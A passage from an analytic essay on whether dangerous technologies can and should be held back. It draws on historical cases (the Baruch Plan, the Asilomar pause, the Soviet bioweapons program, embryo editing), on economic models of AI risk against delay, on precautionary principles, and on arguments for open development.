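Third, More and Kurzweil warn that bans leave dangerous technologies to the least responsible people. This argument holds only if such people are close enough to developing the technology to succeed, and if having it ourselves would protect us from them, as a nuclear arsenal might but mirror bacteria would not.

Suppose a new technology has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster if a careful laboratory develops it and a 10 percent chance if a careless one does, and that only the first to finish matters. If the careful laboratory drops out and the careless one is certain to finish, the risk doubles from 5 to 10 percent. But if the careless laboratory has only a 40 percent chance of finishing without its rival's discoveries to copy, the risk falls to 4 percent. People who make the third claim usually assume what they most need to show, that the careless laboratory is certain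 to finish.

### The atomic bomb and the Baruch Plan

Atomic weapons were a very hard test of restraint, because one country already had them and its main rival badly wanted them. In March 1946 a group of American consultants including Robert Oppenheimer completed the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the two men who led the work.

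The consultants thought inspections alone could not control national nuclear programs. They proposed that a new United Nations agency own all the world's uranium mines, refineries and other facilities that could contribute to a bomb. A country found running its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for. Countries could still operate power stations, using fuel treated so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Scientists at the time wrongly believed such treatment was possible. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would gain a decisive lead if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

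President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives liked him. Baruch made it tougher. In his speech to the UN that June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the delegates they were choosing "between the quick and the dead". He wanted swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their secrecy about their research and about their uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

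Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish its own violators. Each side asked the other to give up its main advantage first.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals on December 30, 1946, with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

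Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspections, but this may have been mostly for show. One of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

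Many American officials didn't want to give theirs up either. They expected to keep their monopoly for many years, partly because Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it. Two senior American science advisers had predicted in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was much closer to the truth.

The two countries also had a problem with inspections that good faith might not have solved. Inspections thorough enough to find a secret bomb program would have exposed much of the Soviet military to a rival that already had the bomb, while the limited inspections that the Soviets could safely accept would probably have missed such a program.

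This is good evidence that rival states may refuse to give up a weapon they consider decisive. But the United States and the Soviet Union never made this agreement, so the case doesn't show that agreements fail once countries make them. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that it is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what is called recombinant DNA, and to put it into bacteria, which would copy it as they multiplied. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents to DNA that could enter *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. He put off the experiment after other scientists objected.

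In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody inspected laboratories, and the signatories couldn't punish anyone. But they were leaders in a small field where scientists depended on one another for jobs, grants and publication. No laboratory is known to have broken the pause.

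About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to let most recombinant DNA research resume. Laboratories would match their precautions to the estimated risk, and for riskier experiments they would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar rules in 1976 for the scientists it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared dangers did not appear.

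Competition soon put pressure on the rules. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard team to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public didn't learn what had happened for months.

Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to stop promising work without police or a treaty. But the pause lasted only about seven months, the scientists expected to resume, and little money was at stake yet. Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, was founded the year after the meeting. Persuading the same scientists to give up the field for good would have been much harder.

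The organizers also left biological warfare off the agenda. The scientists at Asilomar discussed how to avoid making a dangerous germ by accident while the Soviet Union was setting out to develop such germs as weapons.

### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet program

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research. Joy called this a "shining example of relinquishment" because the Americans asked for nothing in return.

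The decision was easier because the United States could threaten to answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Germs were also slow and unpredictable weapons, and a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would help weak countries more than a superpower. But American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that spraying germs or toxins from aircraft could cause casualties across a very large area.

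The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it set up no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons program. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that pretended to do only civilian work on drugs and vaccines. At its height, the whole program employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and used genetic engineering to make germs harder to treat.

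In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons program became clear to Western governments only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

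AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* cites Soviet biological weapons research as its best example of a government secretly doing something widely considered unethical. That research is also the best historical support for More's fear that only the responsible would disarm, because the Soviet Union broke a ban for nearly two decades and outsiders learned most of what they knew about it from a defector.

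But this doesn't show that the United States should have kept its own program. American anthrax would not have protected Americans from Soviet smallpox, but vaccines and detectors, which the convention allowed, might have. American restraint didn't provoke the Soviet program either, since that program had begun decades earlier. The American promise may have had little effect on the Soviets partly because they couldn't check it. Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

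Joy expected verification to be harder the more a forbidden activity resembled a permitted one. This is a serious problem for biological weapons, because a vaccine factory and a germ weapons factory use much of the same equipment. Countries spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive laboratories. The Soviets had worried about much the same thing in 1946.

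### Editing human embryos

*Germline editing* changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting person can pass the change to their children. It became much easier after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the method was safe and had broad public support.

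In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. The editing had little medical purpose, since there were already safe ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting his children. It also failed to reproduce the natural mutation known to protect against the virus. A Chinese court found that He and his colleagues had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, but none stopped him or warned the public.

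One determined scientist with a small team was enough to break the norm, but others didn't rush to follow him. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to edit embryos for pregnancy. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and no pregnancy is known to have followed. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021, and about 70 countries prohibit the practice. Since 2015, a clause in annual US spending laws has kept the Food and Drug Administration from considering requests to try it. At the end of 2025, seven years after He Jiankui's announcement, the three children born from his experiment were still the only publicly known cases.

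Berg, who had organized the pause of 1974, joined 17 other scientists and ethicists in 2019 to call for a global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies, which they suggested might last five years. Governments never agreed to one. In May 2025 three organizations in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. One of them represents companies that treat existing patients. These companies have a commercial reason to support restraint, because a scandal over edited babies could damage their business.

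Other companies entered the field that year. Manhattan Genomics said it wanted to correct inherited diseases in embryos. Preventive, another startup, raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and said it would go further only if the research showed that it could be. Neither had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025.

So far, most people have lost little by not editing embryos. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few need editing. This could change if editing became safe and parents would pay for children who were taller, cleverer or less likely to develop heart disease. A clinic in one permissive country could then serve customers from around the world.

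A ban on germline editing is also unusual because it can remain useful after someone violates it. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and other countries could respond by tightening their rules. A single violation of a ban on mirror bacteria might cause damage that nobody could undo, so the same record of compliance would be far less reassuring.

### Surveys of technologies that people left alone

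Researchers have also looked for less famous cases. AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, collects "resisted technological temptations". AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back over harms that would not directly affect them. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three in detail:

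- **Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight.** AI Impacts estimates that this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only about a thousandth as much. Opposition from climate scientists and activists prevented most of the research.
- **Nuclear power.** Some countries banned it or made it very expensive, at a cost that sometimes reached tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Safety oversight made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.
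- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers can test a vaccine quickly by deliberately infecting volunteers. For COVID-19, no such trial took place until several vaccines had been approved by the usual methods. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

These cases suggest how restraint can last without a treaty. Regulators are blamed if they approve something harmful but get little credit if they approve something useful, so they tend to refuse. A slowdown can also sustain itself. Nuclear plants were becoming cheaper as companies built more of them, until protests and regulations from around 1970 reduced the number of new plants. Builders then had fewer chances to learn, which helped keep prices high and discouraged more construction.

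Restraint can also end quickly. In 2006, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing ways to cool the planet, and the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold over the next two years.

AI Impacts is most uncertain about who could have collected this value. A faster vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. The benefits of cooling the planet would be spread over billions of people, most of whom would never pay the company that did it. The companies therefore had much less reason to go ahead than the total value suggests. Dangerous technologies often have the opposite problem, because the developer keeps the profit while everyone else bears much of the risk. The fact that companies passed up these public benefits is therefore weak evidence that a developer would pass up a large profit.

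The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies being held back, many of which he says need much more study. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he reports that governments considered or started roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got beyond the planning stage.

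One objection is that many of these technologies weren't worth having. No army needed Teller's bomb, since smaller ones could already destroy any city. Maas also lists electric cars, which lost ground in the early 20th century. He attributes this partly to buyers considering gasoline cars more masculine, but heavy batteries and short range would explain much of the decline. If people abandoned a technology because it worked badly, that isn't evidence that they would give up a useful one.

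Maas replies that hindsight makes abandoned technologies look worse than they were. People forget the weapons that nobody built, or assume they could never have worked. Biological weapons support his point. The United States decided it was better off without them at about the time the Soviet Union decided to expand its program, though both governments were looking at much the same technology. A technology's value to a government depends partly on what other weapons the government has and what it thinks its rivals are doing, and both can change.

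### What lasting restraint has in common

The four main cases differ in several ways that seem to matter.

| Case | Military value | Profit at the time | Could others see a violation? | Who could do it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1946 | Very high | Small | A test, yes, but not early work | One state, with others a few years behind | No agreement |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Not the main concern | Small | Mostly when scientists published | Dozens of laboratories | The pause held for about seven months |
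| Biological weapons, from 1969 | Disputed | Almost none | Rarely | Many states | The United States stopped, while the Soviet Union cheated |
| Germline editing, from 2015 | Almost none | Small, but could grow | Often only after a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | Three known births by the end of 2025 |

Restraint lasted best when the people holding back gave up little money or military power. It also helped if they belonged to a profession whose members could damage one another's careers, or if they could get most of the benefit another way, as parents can with embryo testing. Few countries could build an atomic bomb in 1946, but that didn't help much because those countries considered the bomb vital. Being able to see violations seems to matter most when somebody has a strong reason to cheat. Biologists kept to their 1974 pause without inspections, but a treaty that also lacked them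 did little to restrain the Soviet military.

Four cases can't establish these patterns, though they are plausible. If we count recombinant DNA and germline editing as successes and the other two as failures, restraint succeeded in two of the four. Even in a random sample of all attempts at restraint, that result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. These are famous cases, not a random sample, and someone else could reasonably count the American decision on biological weapons as a success or He's experiment as a failure of restraint.

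The cases can still refute sweeping claims. The 1974 pause shows that a promising technology can be delayed, and the Soviet program shows that not every ban can be made to work. We can't infer from either example how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

A longer list would not solve this by itself, because it could still undercount or overcount successful restraint. Historians may never hear of a technology that its inventors quietly dropped, and restraint can seem to have succeeded when a program is continuing in secret. To estimate the odds, researchers would need to list every technology that people seriously proposed to restrict at a given date, regardless of what happened later, and then follow all of them.

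## What restraint costs, and who carries the burden of proof

Holding a technology back can be a mistake even when the restriction works. The most obvious objection is that people go on dying of whatever the technology would have cured. If it would save a million lives a year, 5 million people would die because of a five-year delay, so the delay is justified only if it prevents something at least as bad.

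Suppose the danger is human extinction, which would kill all 8 billion people now alive. If a five-year delay results in 5 million deaths that the technology would have prevented, it has to lower the chance of extinction by 5 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points, to save as many lives on average as are lost. If the technology would prevent 30 million deaths a year, roughly half of all deaths, the same delay results in 150 million deaths and has to lower the chance by about 1.9 points.

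| Deaths prevented each year | Cost of a five-year delay | Break-even, counting people alive now | Break-even, counting 100 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 million lives | 0.06 points | 0.000005 points |
| 30 million | 150 million lives | 1.9 points | 0.00015 points |
| 62 million (all deaths) | 310 million lives | 3.9 points | 0.0003 points |

(The last column uses Michael Huemer's estimate of how many people have yet to live if humanity lasts a million years.)

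These thresholds look low, but a particular delay may not reduce risk enough to meet them. If an experiment has only a 0.01 percent chance of ending humanity, no delay could lower the risk by 0.06 percentage points. A halt also does not reduce the risk if somebody else does the same work on the same schedule.

The calculation also treats every death as an equal loss. If the people saved would gain only 10 years each, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the thresholds fall by three quarters. But if the technology would let people live for centuries, everyone who dies too soon loses those centuries, and the original thresholds are about right again.

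All of this concerns delaying a technology. Giving one up permanently also deprives every later generation of it, so we can't judge that choice fairly if we count only people alive now.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Including 100 trillion future people lowers the break-even point by a factor of more than 10,000. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that our region of the universe could support far more, about 10²³ people at a time, so every second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives.

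Bostrom took this as an argument for caution rather than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 10 million years is only 1 percent of one billion. He therefore calculated that lowering the risk of extinction, or of a comparable permanent loss, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The answer is different for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, lives that never begin are no loss to anybody. Extinction is still a disaster, but so is dying of old age shortly before a cure arrives, which makes the speed of technological progress much more important.

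Even someone who counts future people equally may doubt that the future is so valuable. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, describes a challenge by the philosopher David Thorstad. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, forever, it can expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing all the risk from this century would add only one. Bostrom's enormous numbers depend on the risk falling close to zero at some point and staying there.

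### Surgery or Russian roulette?

More than 20 years later, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) did the calculation for existing people only. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares building one to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

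He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that success would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to build superintelligence now or never, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

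But people can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which it falls, m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ is the death rate after success (1/1,400). If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these delays:

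| Risk falls each year by | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its value | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People don't need to wait long if safety research goes very fast, and they often gain too little by waiting if it goes very slowly.

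The model overestimates how many people die during a short delay. It spreads deaths evenly over time, so 2.5 percent of people die each year, but the real figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population per year. Putting that figure into the formula lengthens the delay from 8 months to about 11 years for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people alive today will die at higher rates as they age, but the correction is still large.

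Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favors moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Computer chips might keep improving, so that AI leaps forward when the pause ends. Governments might exempt their militaries, or a temporary halt might never end. None of these costs appears in the break-even table.

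In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called Bostrom's position "accelerationism" and found it abhorrent. That label fits the now-or-never calculation better than the timing model, in which the best delay is nearly four years if the risk starts at 50 percent and halves each year. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned readers not to fixate on the numbers and said anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider important factors he had left out.

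### How much risk is economic growth worth?

Holding back a technology may mean giving up wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, around six times average annual consumption per person. A 1 percent risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. A 2 percent risk costs 12 percent, which is more than the gain, so society should stop at once.

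With the 1 percent risk, society should eventually stop as well, because staying alive becomes more valuable as people get richer. It should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. The timing depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a 33 percent total risk of extinction. When γ is 2, extra consumption can't raise well-being above a fixed ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent.

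Jones says he made up the yearly risks to illustrate the tradeoff. In a second model, he avoided having to guess them by calculating the largest one-time risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. The model discounts the future at 2 percent a year, and half of that comes from the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 percent, which makes the future worth a third more, so people would accept a 25 percent risk even without any gain in wealth.

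One of Jones's results seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. When he gave the future more weight in a case with infinite consumption, longer lives and a γ of 2, the acceptable risk rose from 30 to 91 percent. It rose because his model allows only using AI or never using it, and refusing it would mean shorter lives in every later generation. If people could get the same benefits later at less risk, caring more about the future would be a reason to wait.

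Jones agrees that delay may be best while safety research can still lower the risk. Tom Houlden added safety progress to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, and in the corrected code from August 2025, pausing is best in some cases.

### Going slowly in order to learn

Waiting to adopt a new technology can be worthwhile even if nobody makes it safer, because people may learn how dangerous it is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modeled a technology that spreads through many industries and might turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries cannot go back to the old technology.

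In their example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimate falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as the estimate falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points.

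If the new technology raises growth by 1.8 percentage points, adoption should take almost 60 years. The higher growth rate slows adoption because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when something goes wrong. If the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth favors faster adoption.

In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting with the most harmful uses because those can be the most profitable. A uniform tax across industries can't correct the order, but a government can keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until more is known.

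Their model assumes that people learn at the same rate whether or not they use the technology. That is plausible for a slow side effect that researchers can study in a few places. If only widespread use would reveal the danger, people learn much less by waiting.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allowed for learning both from use and from the passage of time, and for a company that knows more than its regulator and cares less about harm. They found that the best guarantee against a bad result is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The company can still go more slowly if it privately learns something worrying. But the regulator has to start with an estimate of how likely the technology is to be dangerous, and people often disagree about that.

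Restraint may also cost less than the length of the delay suggests. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its models at the usual pace. Because its computing power quadruples every year, starting a year late means that the same development takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. In the main scenario, this cuts the risk of permanently losing control of AI from 75 to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

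Those figures depend on safety research being productive enough, and nobody has measured how much protection it provides. The 75 percent is again the AI Futures Project's judgment. Gan also leaves out deaths that earlier medical advances would have prevented, so the 13 percent is only part of the harm from restraint.

### Could faster growth be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that slowing technology in general may increase the total risk. Suppose civilization must pass through a dangerous stage in which the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. If technology advances twice as fast and the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 4.9 percent. A civilization that stayed at this stage forever would eventually go extinct.

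They also expect wealth to make people more careful. A poor society may accept a dangerous factory that a rich one can afford to refuse, because it needs the income. The yearly risk might therefore rise as technology advances and then fall as people spend more on safety. In one of their examples, humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

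The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from its continued existence. If each new invention is like one pull in Russian roulette, pulling faster doesn't change the odds of surviving six pulls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the effect of speed is uncertain in this case, and that stopping altogether would be safest.

They also assume that all technologies speed up together and that governments respond sensibly, but neither is certain. Acceleration could make things worse if AI advanced faster but the institutions that control it did not. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that people may never pay for safety if powerful AI systems acquire fixed values before anyone recognizes the danger.

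The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* says that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping technology in general, but not against stopping a particular experiment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their argument doesn't count against regulating risky technologies.

### Who has to prove what

All these calculations need probabilities. When people can't agree on any, they often argue about who should have to prove their case. Under American law, the answer depends on the product. A drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but for most consumer goods, the government has to show that a product is dangerous before banning it.

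Under the *weak precautionary principle*, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective protection against serious harm. Governments adopted a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration. The principle doesn't require anyone to prove that a technology is safe, and few people object to it.

The *strong precautionary principle* forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, leans toward this principle by putting the burden of proof on the activity's supporters.

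The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a related rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). When a technology could threaten humanity's existence, he thought people should give bad forecasts priority over good ones. He reasoned that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil, and that nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of future generations. He allowed a desperate gamble to escape a supreme evil, but not to improve a tolerable life.

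Jonas's rule needs some way to decide which bad forecasts to take seriously, because if every imaginable disaster counted, it would forbid nearly everything. But requiring a forecast to be plausible means roughly judging its probability, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected more broadly in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution forbids every option, including restraint. Banning nuclear power may lead to more deaths from coal smoke, and keeping a drug off the market may kill patients it would have saved. In his view, the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, they tend to fear new risks more than familiar ones and to assume that nature is benign.

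Sunstein favored a narrower rule for catastrophes. If the worst outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to them, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while considering what would be lost by choosing it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner added in 2006 that the threat must be realistic, and that people must care relatively little about the gains they give up. That last condition is hard to meet when the gains include saving millions of lives.

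Max More, who had criticized Joy's proposal in 2000, answered the precautionary principle with a *proactionary principle* in 2004. It values the freedom to innovate highly and puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They should rely on science rather than popular fears, count the benefits a restriction would prevent, and deal with known threats before hypothetical ones. This corrects the bias Sunstein described, but it suits dangers that give some warning, and an engineered germ might give none.

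### Golden rice

Genetically modified rice is a good test of these rules. Vitamin A deficiency blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of going blind. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues announced that they had engineered rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. *Time* magazine put Potrykus on its cover and said the rice could save a million children a year.

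In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow golden rice. In April 2024, a court there revoked the permit after Greenpeace and others petitioned against it. The court cited the precautionary principle and the lack of scientific certainty about the rice's safety.

The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that delay had cost India at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over about a decade. If a child who dies loses 60 years, that is equivalent to about 23,000 deaths over the whole period. This is a terrible loss, but far smaller than a million children a year, even allowing for other countries.

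Opponents weren't responsible for all of the delay. The original rice contained too little beta-carotene, and a version with far more didn't appear until 2005. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that disappointing harvests were a major obstacle, since farmers won't plant a variety that yields less. Children can also get vitamin A from capsules and other foods, though these don't reach everyone.

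Strong precaution worked badly for golden rice. The rice had passed safety reviews in several countries, and farmers could stop planting it if a problem appeared. Its genes could spread to other rice, but that rice would then contain beta-carotene, which is already in carrots. Weak precaution and the proactionary principle would both allow planting with monitoring. Neither Jonas's rule nor Sunstein's narrower one applies, because golden rice doesn't threaten a catastrophe.

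### When building and not building could both be catastrophic

The rules are harder to apply when either developing a technology or giving it up could lead to catastrophe. Suppose a powerful AI might kill everyone, but without it, humanity might be unable to stop an engineered plague that would also kill everyone.

| Rule | What it says |
|---|---|
| Weak precaution | Pay for safeguards against both dangers now, but it doesn't say whether to build the AI |
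| Strong precaution | Don't build the AI until someone proves it safe, and don't refuse to build it until someone proves that safe |
| Jonas's rule | Don't build it to improve life, though a gamble might be permissible if humanity would otherwise be destroyed |
| Choosing the least bad worst outcome | A tie, since everyone dies in both |
| Proactionary principle | Compare both dangers, and build unless those who want a ban can make their case |

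Jonas's rule and Bostrom's comparison with surgery conflict most clearly over what counts as a catastrophe. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will eventually die, but humanity can continue through their descendants. Bostrom treats these deaths as the fatal disease. Jonas was concerned with the survival of humanity and thought mortality was partly a blessing, so he would not have risked the species for a cure for aging.

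If the plague left survivors, the tie in the table would disappear. Choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome would then mean doing without the AI, however unlikely the AI was to kill everyone and however likely the plague was. This is hard to accept if people have any evidence about the two probabilities, as they usually do.

Even rough estimates can help decide how long to wait. Suppose the plague has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, and another year of research would cut the AI's risk from 10 to 9 percent. Waiting a year is clearly better for humanity's survival. It is also slightly better for people alive today, even though nearly 0.8 percent of them die each year of other causes and the AI might have saved them all. If another year of research would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, someone who counts only existing people should stop waiting, while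 someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should continue.

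## Whether open development and better defenses protect more than restriction

Besides objecting to the drawbacks of restriction, people who defend open development often think openness makes everyone safer, because it lets more people notice dangers and build defenses. If they are right, safety and progress conflict much less.

"Open" can mean allowing a technology to be developed, publishing the results, or distributing the finished product. An argument for one of these may not support the others. A locksmith, for example, can study how to crack a safe without telling anyone the method, and can explain the method without selling a tool that does it.

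### Four arguments for openness

The best-known argument for open development comes from software. If anyone can read a program's code, many people can look for flaws in it. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a back door in a public compression tool called XZ Utils. Somebody had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust in order to put it there. Freund caught it before it reached most of the world's servers.

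Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it carefully, though. The Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for about two years in public code that secured a large share of the web. The case for open development also depends on somebody being able to repair a flaw after finding it, which is usually possible with a program but not with an escaped germ.

A second argument is that wide access prevents a monopoly of power. This is a good reason to want several holders of a powerful technology, but a handful, such as a few rival AI developers, may be enough. Nine states have nuclear weapons, which already prevents a nuclear monopoly, and few people would feel safer if millions of households had them.

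Third, bans may drive work into secrecy and leave law-abiding people without defenses. Max More, writing for the Extropy Institute, expected less careful developers to refuse even narrow voluntary limits. He therefore wanted open societies to speed up development, since he thought they could defend themselves only by having the most advanced knowledge. That supports letting defenders do the research, but it doesn't show that everyone should be allowed to, because a government can license only some laboratories to study anthrax, for example.

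Finally, defenses often come from the same research as the danger. On January 11, 2020, the virologist Zhang Yongzhen let a colleague post the genome of the new coronavirus online without official permission. The Chinese authorities closed his laboratory the next day. Moderna had designed its vaccine by January 13. Publication helped defenders greatly and gave attackers little, since the virus was already spreading. The case for publishing the genome of the 1918 flu in 2005 was weaker, because nobody was catching that virus anymore.

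| Argument | Permission to develop | Publishing results | Distributing the finished technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people find flaws | Weak support | Strong, if someone can fix the flaws | Partial, since invited testers can find flaws too |
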